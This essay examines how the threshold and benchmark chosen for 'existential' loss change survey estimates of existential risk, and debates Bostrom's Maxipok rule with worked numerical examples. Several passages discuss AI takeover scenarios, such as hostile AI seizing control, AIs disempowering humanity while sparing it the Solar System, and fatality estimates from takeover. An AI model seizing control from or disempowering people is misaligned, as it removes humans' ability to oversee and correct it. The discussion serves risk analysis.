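The same beliefs about the future could lead someone to report an existential risk of 10% or 80%, depending on which losses they count as existential. Suppose there are five possible futures. The table gives an invented probability for each and the share of the best attainable value that humanity would realize in it. The last two columns show how much value each future loses compared with the best attainable future and compared with the value expected beforehand.

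| Future | Probability | Share of the best value realized | Loss against the best future | Loss against expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Harsh permanent tyranny | 15% | 5% | 95% | 89% |
| Permanent stagnation | 25% | 30% | 70% | 34% |
| Prosperity with serious flaws | 30% | 60% | 40% | None |
| Nearly ideal | 20% | 95% | 5% | None |

Measured against the best attainable future, only extinction and the tyranny lose more than 90% of the value, so with a 90% threshold the existential risk is 10% + 15% = 25%. With a 50% threshold, stagnation also counts and the risk is 50%. With a 10% threshold, the flawed prosperity counts too and the risk is 80%.

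The expected value, as a percentage of the best attainable value, is

0.10 × 0 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.25 × 30 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.20 × 95 = 45.25%.

Measured against this, the risk is 10% with a 90% threshold, 25% with a 50% threshold and 50% with a 10% threshold. The flawed prosperity never counts, because it is better than what people could have expected.

The benchmark can matter as much as the threshold. With the threshold at 50%, changing the benchmark from the best future to expected value lowers the risk from 50% to 25%. Raising the threshold to 90% while keeping the best future as the benchmark has the same effect.

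When loss is measured against the best future, every threshold from 70% to just under 95% gives a risk of 25%, so nobody with these beliefs would need to choose between 75% and 90%. But a small change in an outcome's estimated value can change the risk a lot. The tyranny loses 89% of the expected value, just short of the 90% threshold. If it realized 4.5% of the best value instead of 5%, it would lose just over 90%, and the risk would rise from 10% to 25%.

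### Two ways to read "drastically less"

Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk didn't define the threshold and only partly defined the benchmark. He asked separately how likely it was that the future's value would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity didn't do enough technical AI safety research, and because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. Among the 44 people who replied, the median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means about 30% and 40%. Answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

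One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, found the phrase confusing because it could describe either a future far better than the present that might have been better still, or the destruction of the world. The respondent tried to "split the difference", and would have given a higher number on the first reading and a lower one on the second.

So this person's 20% isn't an estimate of either outcome. Someone with the beliefs in the table might read "drastically less" as a loss of more than 10% of the best value, which has a probability of 80%, or more than 90%, which has a probability of 25%. Averaging these probabilities would give about 52%, which isn't the probability of any group of futures in the table.

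The wording clearly changed this respondent's numbers, but one comment isn't enough to tell how far it moved the medians. Other respondents had trouble with different parts of the questions. One answered 50% to the second question but thought 15% might be closer on a narrow reading. Taken literally, the question seemed to include futures that fall short because people never build sufficiently advanced AI, which isn't what most people mean by AI failing to do what they want.

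As a benchmark for the first question, Bensinger asked people to imagine an otherwise similar world that made a huge effort on AI safety, with perhaps ten thousand researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years. The choice of benchmark matters because even a very careful world might fall well short of the ideal. If that world would realize 65% of the best attainable value, a future that realizes 60% has lost only about 8% by Bensinger's benchmark but 40% compared with the best future. He gave no benchmark for the second question, and one respondent asked which worlds to compare.

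### A broader definition and lower answers

Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) surveyed a similar group in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They wrote to 135 researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. In the discussion of Bensinger's results, a member of the team said that their respondents' estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe due to AI had a median of 10% and a mean of 23%.

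This is surprising, because Clarke and his colleagues' definition was broader than Bensinger's second question. They used Bostrom's 2013 wording and explicitly included cases in which people misuse AI, or survive but use it so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. If people had answered strictly by the definitions, the broader one should have produced higher estimates.

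The team member suggested that "drastically less than it could have been" may simply sound more likely than "existential catastrophe". Some respondents may also have taken the second phrase to mean extinction, even though they were given a definition. Bensinger pointed to the answer format. His survey let people write any number, while the other offered a menu with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

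The two groups of respondents also differed. Of those who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he also worked, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. The mean answer to his second question was 80% among the institute's staff and 28% among people from the other named organizations. Because the surveys differed in so many ways, we can't tell from the gap between their results how much the wording mattered.

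Clarke and colleagues surveyed researchers mainly to find out which scenarios they considered most likely, assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. In one scenario, a hostile AI takes over and the future contains "very little of what we value". In another, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses "some influence over the future". The first scenario is an existential catastrophe on any of the proposed thresholds, but the second is one only if losing some influence means losing a good deal of value.

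Each of the five scenarios received a median between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" received 20%. But answers varied widely, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more. Some of this disagreement may have been about what counts as existential. With a 90% threshold measured against the best future, extinction makes up 10 of the 25 percentage points of risk in the five-future table, or 40%. With a 10% threshold, it makes up 10 of 80, or 12.5%. So two people with the same beliefs about the future but different thresholds could give very different probabilities that an existential catastrophe, if one happened, would be extinction.

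### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

A survey can avoid the word "drastically" by asking whether humans will be alive and in control. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%.

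This wording includes disasters that people survive, sets a date, and doesn't require anyone to estimate the value of the best possible future. But respondents still had to decide what counted as disempowerment. One didn't count a future in which human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and "few to none of our values are preserved". A third wondered how much control most people have over their own time even now.

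The wording also leaves open how much value disempowerment destroys. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. If AIs governed well and people flourished under them, humanity could be permanently disempowered and still realize most of the future's value. Conversely, the stagnation in the table loses 70% of the best value, but it isn't disempowerment if people remain in charge throughout.

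A permanent human dictatorship is harder to classify, because nearly everyone would be powerless but a few humans would have all the power. This case matters to many of the survey's respondents, since 43 of the 59 wanted more resources to go towards preventing people from using AI to seize power. Some of them may have included such a regime in their 25% or 34%, and others may have left it out.

The 2026 median of 25% falls between Bensinger's two medians of 20% and 30%, but the questions differed so much that even a large change in opinion might not show up in the medians. Bensinger asked only about failures involving AI, set no date, and asked about lost value. The summit's organizers asked about any cause, set a deadline of 2100, and asked about survival and control.

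### Is surviving in one solar system "doom"?

People who work on AI often state their "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause a terrible outcome. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. A 2025 dispute was about a much more comfortable outcome, in which humanity survives but gets only a tiny share of the cosmos.

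In *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025), Vladimir Nesov imagines that AIs leave humanity the Solar System instead of a significant share of the 4 billion galaxies it could otherwise reach. He thinks many people wouldn't call this doom, although it clearly meets Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Someone could therefore put p(doom) at 20% and existential risk at 90% to 98%.

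Nesov worries that people defend the first number while letting listeners infer that the second is low too. He mentions that Ben Mann of the AI company Anthropic put existential risk at 0 to 10%. Nesov finds this an unusual claim if Mann was using Bostrom's definition rather than just talking about extinction.

The gap between the two numbers depends on how likely AIs are to take over and then spare people. Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that this outcome is likely if AI development continues on its present course. Keeping humanity alive would take very little of a superintelligent civilization's resources, so even slight concern for people might be enough. He compares this to humans, who probably wouldn't let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took few resources and was completely safe. Handing over a large share of the galaxies would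 mean giving up far more, so slight concern wouldn't be enough.

One reader objected that the sunlight Earth needs would be worth about as much to such AIs as a couple of dollars to a billionaire, and that billionaires don't give everyone a couple of dollars. Nesov replied that philanthropy does exist, and that humanity as a whole is a much more noticeable cause than any one person. If the reader is right and AI takeover nearly always means extinction, counting comfortable survival as "doom" would barely change estimates of the risk, because such survival would be very rare.

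Commenters disagreed about what "x-risk" and "doom" should mean. One wanted to reserve "x-risk" for outcomes in which everyone dies and use "doom" for bad futures with survivors, which almost reverses Nesov's usage. Another wanted "doom" to cover all four of Bostrom's 2002 kinds of existential risk. A third thought it absurd to put missing out on galaxies that nobody owns in the same category as the violent death of everyone alive. That commenter measured the loss against the present, whereas Nesov measures it against what humanity could have had.

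Raising the threshold doesn't resolve the dispute. One commenter counted only losses above about 99.999%, far stricter than any threshold Ord or Greaves had in mind. But if each of the 4 billion galaxies has a hundred billion stars, the Sun is one of 4 × 10²⁰ stars. If value is proportional to resources, staying in the Solar System would lose humanity much more than 99.999% of the future's value, and would still be an existential catastrophe.

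The same commenter suggested using a fixed amount of value instead, as Kiely does. A future would count as an existential catastrophe if it was worth no more than a thousand times the lives of the happiest billion people in 2024. Ten billion people living equally happy lives of a hundred years each would pass that mark in 10,000 years. A flourishing Solar System would easily avoid counting as a catastrophe under this test, though it would count as one under the 99.999% test.

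In another reply, a commenter argued that AIs willing to leave people the Solar System must share some human values, and would probably do broadly good things elsewhere too. Bostrom's definition is about intelligent life that originated on Earth, which can include AIs. Nesov counts AIs as part of humanity's future only if people would endorse them on reflection as a good part of it. The loss could therefore range from very little of the future's value, if the AIs filled the galaxies with lives that people would endorse in this way, to nearly all of it, if they filled them with something worthless.

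Nesov is right that a low p(doom) doesn't imply a low existential risk, but his example, in which people get one star, is less clear-cut than he suggests. That outcome is an existential catastrophe only if humanity's small share contains a small part of the possible value and the AIs don't make up for this with the rest. Neither condition follows from the size of that share.

### Which estimates can be compared

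The safest comparisons are between answers to the same question, with the same date and cause. The research group AI Impacts provides several such comparisons in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It randomly gave each person one of three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians were all 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. A separate question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" also had a median of 5%.

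These results show that changes in wording don't always change the answers much. However, all four questions were about outcomes roughly as bad as extinction. None was about losing half of the future's value, so we can't tell from the researchers' answers how their estimates would change if the threshold moved that far.

The versions weren't perfectly consistent either. The general version, which covered any way AI might cause the disaster, had a median of 5%, while the version that covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI had a median of 10%. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster with any cause. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

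In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the general version of the question, word for word. Their median answer was 10%, twice the researchers' median. Their mean was also about 10%, but the researchers' mean was 16%, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. So even with identical wording, the models seem more worried than the researchers if one compares medians, but less worried if one compares means. Kauk also warns that the models are probably repeating what people have written, including earlier surveys, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about the risk.

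Small changes to a question make comparison harder. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the same question. The audience's mean estimate before the event was about 50%. But the organizers had added a condition that AI progress be "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of asking for exact numbers. They also surveyed people who had chosen to attend, more than two years after the researchers answered. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

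Lists of famous people's p(doom) are the least reliable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) introduces such a list with a survey figure for extinction, though it warns that the people on it define doom differently and often give no time frame. The list has Paul Christiano at 46%, which is his probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. It consists of 22% for AI takeover, 9% for most people dying in other ways, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as creating a lasting dystopia. He puts the probability that most people die, a broader category than extinction, at only 20%. Anyone who compares his 46% with someone else's estimate of extinction is therefore using a number more than twice as large as it should be.

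Estimates that use a threshold based on deaths can also be mistaken for estimates of existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than a tenth of the people alive on a given date being dead five years later. The median expert put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These two figures can be compared with each other because the same panel used the same definition for both, but neither is an estimate of existential risk with a threshold of 10% of the future's value. A war that killed 11% of people would count as a catastrophe under the report's definition even if humanity recovered completely, and a permanent tyranny established without bloodshed would not.

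A further estimate can sometimes connect two figures that aren't directly comparable. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive on average, and would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Someone who accepts this and puts the chance of takeover at 40% should put the chance of extinction through takeover at 40% × 25% = 10%. The other 30 percentage points are takeovers that some people survive. Whether those takeovers belong in an estimate of existential risk depends on how much of the future's value would remain.

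## Does it matter for decisions where the line falls?

People who choose actions by expected value don't have to decide which losses are existential. They multiply the value of each possible future by its probability, add up the results, and pick the action with the highest total. The threshold affects decisions only when people follow a rule that refers to it, and the best-known such rule is Maxipok.

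Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people who want to help humankind as a whole. He argues that an existential catastrophe would destroy so much expected value that reducing the risk of one should dominate their choices.

Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike, however much they differ in value. Suppose an action would raise the value of the future from 40% of the best attainable value to 80%. If a loss of more than half is existential, the action turns a certain catastrophe into a certain OK outcome, and under Maxipok no action could matter more. If only losses above 90% are existential, the future is OK with or without the action, so Maxipok gives no reason to take it, even though it would double the future's value.

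### Beckstead's objection

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, agrees with Bostrom that the far future matters most, but doubts that reducing existential risk is always the best way to improve it. Bostrom had shown that lowering the risk does more good than speeding up development. Beckstead points out that people might also make smaller lasting changes to the future's value, and that Bostrom's argument doesn't show that these matter less.

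His model is path dependence, in which an early and partly accidental choice becomes hard to reverse. People still use the QWERTY keyboard because it suited typewriters and everyone learned it. The US Constitution could easily have been different, but it still affects policy and is hard to change. Later generations can usually fix problems they inherit, but they won't if their values have changed so much that they no longer see a problem, or if switching is no longer worth the expense.

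Preventing extinction is worth far more than making the future one millionth better, but people rarely get to choose between the two. If the same effort could either lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million or make the future one millionth better for certain, the improvement would be worth ten times as much. As Beckstead says, one problem being bigger than another is only a weak reason to work on it. It also matters how easy each problem is to solve and how many people are already trying.

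He would therefore keep most of Bostrom's argument but replace "reduce existential risk" with "improve the world's development trajectory", which includes preventing catastrophes. He thinks this favours broad efforts, such as improving education, science and political institutions, because nobody can predict which particular small changes will last.

### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom answered in an e-mail that Beckstead published with the essay. He noted that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until only "maximize expected good" is left. At that point, he wrote, the philosopher has achieved "perfect sterility". To get a useful principle, one has to look at what the world is like.

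He added that many lasting changes for the worse are already existential catastrophes, since being stuck forever in a "radically suboptimal state" is one. The concept is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. If many equally plausible futures lie in between, it is less useful, and people need "a more complicated calculation". One reason he gave to expect a sharp division is that extinction is all or nothing. Another is that civilizations that are good enough may gradually approach the best possible path.

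Aird's view that the exact threshold hardly matters and Bostrom's defence of the concept both depend on few likely futures falling between very bad and very good. Beckstead accepted that whether this is true was a key question, but thought people would need to be highly confident of such a sharp division before they could set smaller changes aside.

Bostrom also conceded that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously and have similarly continuous effects on the long-term outcome, which a fuller analysis should take into account. Maxipok doesn't require direct methods like asteroid defence either, so someone could follow it by improving education. Ord likewise says in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that avoiding existential risk isn't the only way to shape the long-term future. If humanity's values become fixed at some stage, improving them beforehand could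 do good for millions of years.

### The world government case

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe a choice in which following Maxipok would do harm. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce this to 0%, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

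If the full future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value without the world government is 0.99 × 100 = 99. With it, humanity certainly survives, but the future is worth only 95. Removing the risk adds 1 and the damage to the surviving future subtracts 5, so the world government lowers the expected value by 4. Someone who follows Maxipok and doesn't regard a 5% loss as existential would still choose the world government, because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%.

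MacAskill and Assadi give a general formula for splitting an action's effect in this way. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 stands for doing nothing useful and 1 for taking the action. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the action changes the expected value by

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

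The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the surviving future better or worse. For the world government, the two impacts are (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 and 1 × (95 − 100) = −5.

If a 5% loss is itself an existential catastrophe, the world government would raise the probability of existential catastrophe from 1% to 100%, and Maxipok would instead require rejecting it. So two people could agree on every fact and value in this case, both follow Maxipok, and make opposite choices because one has a lower threshold for what counts as existential.

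A low threshold gives the right answer here only by luck. If the weapons carried a 10% chance of extinction, the expected value would be 90 without the government and 95 with it, so the government would be worth having. Someone who counts a 5% loss as existential would still reject it, because it would make such a loss certain.

| Chance of extinction without the government | Effect of the government on expected value | Maxipok, if a 5% loss isn't existential | Maxipok, if a 5% loss is existential |
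|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4 | Accept (wrong) | Reject (right) |
| 10% | +5 | Accept (right) | Reject (wrong) |

No threshold gives the right answer in both cases, because the loss is the same size in each and only the risk differs. Deciding correctly requires comparing the 5% loss with the risk, which is not possible under Maxipok. A low threshold also makes the formula misleading, because the formula assumes that catastrophes leave nothing of value, even when the future keeps 95% of its value.

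### Are likely futures all or nothing?

Bostrom's reply rests on an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Under this assumption, the value of the future is almost certain to be either close to zero or close to some specific high value, whatever anyone does. If so, people could improve the future only by making the high value more likely.

Futures within each of the two groups would have to be very close in value for this to support Maxipok. Even if every possible future were worth either 0 to 1 or 90 to 100, the world government would still be a mistake, because it lowers the future's value from 100 to 95 to remove a 1% risk. MacAskill and Assadi allow for this by assuming that differences within each group are very small, which makes Dichotomy a strong claim. They consider three arguments for it.

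Perhaps civilizations converge on good outcomes, so that any civilization that achieves 1% of the possible value will go on to achieve 90%. But an immortal dictator might learn what was morally best and not care, or might refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

The argument also has an economic version. People's selfish wants are fairly easy to satisfy, while someone who wants to do good can always do more. So in a very rich future, even people who cared only slightly about doing good would spend most of their wealth on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants have no limit either, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies the way others collect stamps. They add that people who spend their wealth on moral aims may have the wrong ones, and fill space with temples to their god. This reply seems right, because the economic argument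 shows at most that people with limitless wants will use most of the resources, and those wants needn't be for anything good.

**Bounded value.** If there is an upper limit to how good the future can be, and a happy civilization on Earth would come close to it, then most futures without a disaster might be nearly as good as possible. This fits the intuition that nobody should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a tiny chance of something better. But the limit must be low enough that most surviving civilizations get near it, and high enough that humanity isn't near it already, since otherwise there would be little left to gain.

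If the limit on value applies to the whole universe, including any aliens, it makes little practical difference. Humanity can then add only a tiny amount to a very large total. Over such a small range, even a curve that eventually flattens out is almost straight, so twice as many good lives would still be about twice as good.

Bad futures can also differ enormously in value if badness has no limit. Making a wonderful civilization ten times larger may not make it ten times better, but making a civilization of tortured beings ten times larger does seem to make it about ten times worse. Preventing the worst futures could then matter more than anything else. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that people with this view should expect humanity's survival to do more harm than good if there is even a one in 10²² chance of the worst outcome, in which suffering fills all the star systems within reach.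 People with this view would therefore have little reason to follow Maxipok.

Perhaps one way of using matter and energy produces vastly more value than nearly all the others. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best product "valorium". A civilization that didn't make it would achieve almost nothing compared with one that did. Their precise version requires the other likely uses with positive value to be, on average, less than a thousandth as good as the best.

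We need to know how people are likely to use resources, not just that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Most possible arrangements of metal aren't cars, but General Motors reliably makes cars because it is trying to. The evidence about how people are likely to use resources is thin. In one survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the next, but people's sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus. A ratio of two is also far below a thousand. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this argument, which seems fair, since the best experiences that evolved brains can have may be little guide to what future minds could feel.

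### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, the future could have an intermediate value. Different groups might settle different parts of space, with only some of them making valorium. If those groups controlled 30% of the resources, the future would achieve about 30% of its possible value. People might be able to increase that share, for example by helping groups with better values get more resources at the start. A small increase would improve the future, but the loss it prevented would be too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

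One reader replied that dividing space could support Dichotomy. If there were a vast number of groups, their differences would average out, so nearly all surviving futures would have about the same total value and nobody could do much to change it. This holds if the groups are independent. But they might all come from a few countries or companies, or receive their territory under a single treaty, in which case an early decision could shift the average.

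The other general objection comes from uncertainty about Dichotomy. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to Dichotomy and a 50% chance to a view on which every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. On the second view, there is an 80% chance that the future's value will be between 10 and 90. Overall, then, they should give a 40% chance to a future in that range, which is far too high for Maxipok to be safe to follow.

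MacAskill and Assadi admit that this argument is too quick. The best futures might be a thousand times better if Dichotomy is true than if it is false, and those futures could then dominate the expected value even for someone who doubts Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi find no good reason to expect such a large difference if Dichotomy rests on convergence or bounded value. If it rests on extremely valuable best uses, some ways of comparing value between moral theories do make the best futures better, but they don't think anyone should be confident in those methods. The reasoning is also hard to stop, because a still more extreme theory, on which the best uses are a hundred thousand times better than the rest, would then dominate instead.

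Maxipok could still be right if only existential catastrophes had permanent effects. The effects of dictatorships, wars and changes in moral beliefs might all fade in time. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this assumption would instead support a narrower rule, to maximize the chance that civilization survives, because a tyranny that fades isn't an existential catastrophe either. The narrower rule also wouldn't support work on preventing AI takeover, since a machine civilization that replaced humanity would still have originated with humans.

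They think lasting effects other than extinction are reasonably likely this century. Advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves exactly and checking the copies against stored originals. Star systems may also be so easy to defend that whoever settles them first keeps them. A dictator who held power for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use AI to make the regime permanent. These are predictions about technology that nobody has tested, but Maxipok depends on the opposite prediction, which has no better evidence behind it.

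### Would most surviving futures be catastrophes?

Even if Dichotomy is false, the threshold might affect few decisions if most surviving futures were close to the best. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that they probably wouldn't be. Its benchmark is a "best feasible" future, one so good that the actual future has only a one in ten thousand chance of turning out at least as well. A future is "near-best" if it has at least 90% of that value and "mostly-great" if it has at least 50%. Moorhouse and MacAskill say there is "nothing magical" about the 50% line, because going from 10% to 20% is worth exactly as much as going from 45% to 55%.

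One way to measure a future's value is to compare it with a gamble. A future is worth less than half as much as the best feasible one if a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. By that test, many futures seem easily worth at least half as much as the best, since few people would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for such a gamble.

However, a single mistake could ruin a future that looks wonderful to the people in it. They might own vast numbers of digital minds that deserve better treatment, or give those minds the vote and lose whatever was distinctively valuable about human life. They might fill the galaxy with blissful beings who have no knowledge or friendships. Whether that would be a tragedy or a triumph depends on whether those things matter or only happiness does. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which answers are correct, but they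 argue that no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view.

A simple model shows how quickly such mistakes add up. In it, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03, because one low factor makes the whole product low. Only one future in a thousand scores above about 0.48, which the table uses as the value of the best future. The table gives the share of futures in this model that would count as existential catastrophes under each threshold and benchmark.

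| Loss that counts as existential | Measured against the best future | Measured against the expected value |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | 81% | 32% |
| More than 50% | 98% | 60% |
| More than 10% | Over 99% | 71% |

Four in five of these futures count as catastrophes under the strictest threshold in the table when measured against the best one, even though humanity doesn't go extinct in any of them.

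The model's five factors and equal probabilities are arbitrary, and the results would be much less bleak if the factors tended to be high together or if value were their sum. But Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion by examining theories of value. If value is proportional to resources, a perfect civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because they estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Views with an upper limit on value are often just as demanding. Suppose goods and bads have separate limits, and one solar system of happiness takes the future halfway to the upper limit. Then one solar system of misery among all those galaxies can be enough to prevent a mostly-great future.

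A small target can still be easy to hit if people aim for it, though. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. The figures in the table are for a world where nobody aims for the best outcome. If people do aim for it, far fewer futures might be catastrophes.

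Calling the rest catastrophes can also misrepresent what they would be like. A contributor to a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one needn't be barren or neutral. It might be today's world with all the harm and pain removed, which would be very strange to call a catastrophe.

### The same actions under different headings

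In *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying two factors: "Surviving", the probability that humanity avoids a near-worthless future this century, and "Flourishing", the average value of the future if it does. He suggests figures of 80% and 10%, which give an expected value of 8% of the best feasible value. On these figures, eliminating the danger of a near-worthless future would add 20% × 10% = 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90% = 72 percentage points, 36 times as much.

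The comparison depends on a very high threshold. In a supplement, MacAskill and Philip Trammell count a future as near-worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so a loss of 99.8% isn't existential. They think this matches how people use the term. MacAskill says much the same in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, a forum post that introduces the series.

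Suppose the 80% chance of survival is made up of a 72% chance of a mediocre future worth 5 and an 8% chance of a very good one worth 55. The average value of the surviving futures is then 10, as in MacAskill's example. But if losses above 90% count as existential, the mediocre futures are catastrophes too, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 8% instead of 80%. Replacing all the catastrophes with very good futures would raise the expected value from 8 to 55, a gain of 47. Perfecting the very good futures would add only 8% × 45 = 3.6.

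| Loss that counts as existential | Gain from eliminating catastrophes | Gain from perfecting the other futures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 99.9% | 2 | 72 |
| More than 90% | 47 | 3.6 |

The possible futures are the same in both rows, and so is the value of anything people might do about them, even though preventing catastrophes looks like a minor problem with the higher threshold and nearly the whole problem with the lower one. A campaign for the rights of digital minds that turned some mediocre futures into very good ones would do just as much good with either threshold.

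Part of the dispute over Maxipok is about how to define existential risk. In a forum *Discussion Thread* on whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures in which people survive, one participant objected that improving those futures *is* a way of reducing existential risk. That is true only if the improvement moves a future across the threshold. The definition can still affect what people do when money and jobs depend on it. If a foundation funds only work on existential risk, its threshold determines which projects it will consider.

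### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects to the claim that Maxipok is false. He argues that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, and that nobody should expect it to be right every time. He would judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules that people might realistically follow.

MacAskill and Assadi test a stronger version of Maxipok, in which any action that is near-best overall in the most important decisions must also be almost as close to the best at preventing catastrophe. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Cotton-Barratt says he might not have accepted this version even when he generally believed in Maxipok. He adds that one case where the rule fails doesn't give people practical guidance for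 finding a better one.

He also suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that would predictably make the long-term future worse would remove more than 90% of its value. If so, most lock-ins worth preventing are existential catastrophes even if the threshold is a 90% loss, and people following Maxipok would rarely overlook one. He accepts exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilization that uses it well and one that doesn't.

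His defence succeeds against anyone who thinks the world government case alone refutes Maxipok, since many useful rules fail in invented cases. But it leaves open how common the exceptions are, and neither side has measured that. We would also need to know how easily each lock-in could be prevented. If nine lock-ins out of ten were existential but nobody could do much about them, while the tenth would destroy 5% of the future's value and was easy to prevent, a rule that ignored the tenth would be a poor guide.

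Another reader defended Maxipok because it is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last. This is a real advantage, but mainly for preventing extinction, because the three governments might disagree just as much about whether a particular world order was a permanent tyranny. A commenter on Forethought's summary of the paper raised the more basic difficulty that people often don't know how to reduce existential risk. Slowing AI development might make the world safer, or it might allow less careful developers to get ahead. The same uncertainty affects every alternative to Maxipok.

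### A line at 0.1%

MacAskill and Assadi want people who care about the long-term future to work on "grand challenges". They define these as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of life originating on Earth by at least 0.1%. Examples include the rights of digital beings, the rules for dividing space, and the institutions in place when advanced AI arrives. The proposals in *Beyond Existential Risk* include a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and treaties that lapse unless governments renew them.

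This is also a threshold, and 0.2% or 0.05% would have worked about as well. But unlike the threshold in Maxipok, it is for identifying which decisions deserve attention, and people can then choose between the options by expected value. The world government is a grand challenge whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%, but people can still accept it in one case and reject it in the other. A mistake about where the line falls also does little harm, since overlooking a decision just below it loses at most about a thousandth of the future's expected value.

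Overlooking many such decisions could do much more damage. A hundred decisions that each reduced the value of the future by 0.05% would together do about as much damage as the world government. The phrase "surrounding decisions" lets people treat a group of related choices as one challenge, but it doesn't specify how large the group should be.

The 0.1% line also does not account for who can influence the decisions. A treaty on space might affect 10% of the future's value but be controlled entirely by a few governments, while a researcher with a modest budget could do more good by working on a problem below the line. Beckstead's warning about big problems applies here as much as it did to existential risk.

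### Reporting the expected loss

People could do without a threshold by stating what fraction of the future's value they expect humanity to lose, as LZ suggested for Bensinger's survey. *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* argues that "existential risk" blurs two quite different ways of affecting the future, and that even careful writers slip into treating a 20% existential risk as an 80% chance of survival. Listing expected losses separately for each kind of future avoids that mistake.

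The five invented futures that gave an existential risk from 10% to 80%, depending on where the line fell, illustrate this. Each future's contribution to the expected loss is its probability multiplied by the share of the best attainable value that would be lost.

| Future | Probability | Value lost | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 100% | 10 points |
| Harsh permanent tyranny | 15% | 95% | 14.25 points |
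| Permanent stagnation | 25% | 70% | 17.5 points |
| Prosperity with serious flaws | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Nearly ideal | 20% | 5% | 1 point |

The total is 54.75% of the best attainable value. Stagnation is the largest contributor, although a 90% threshold would exclude it from existential risk. Flawed prosperity contributes more than extinction does. These figures show how much there is to gain in each case, but they don't show that people should work on stagnation first, because preventing it might be much harder than preventing extinction.

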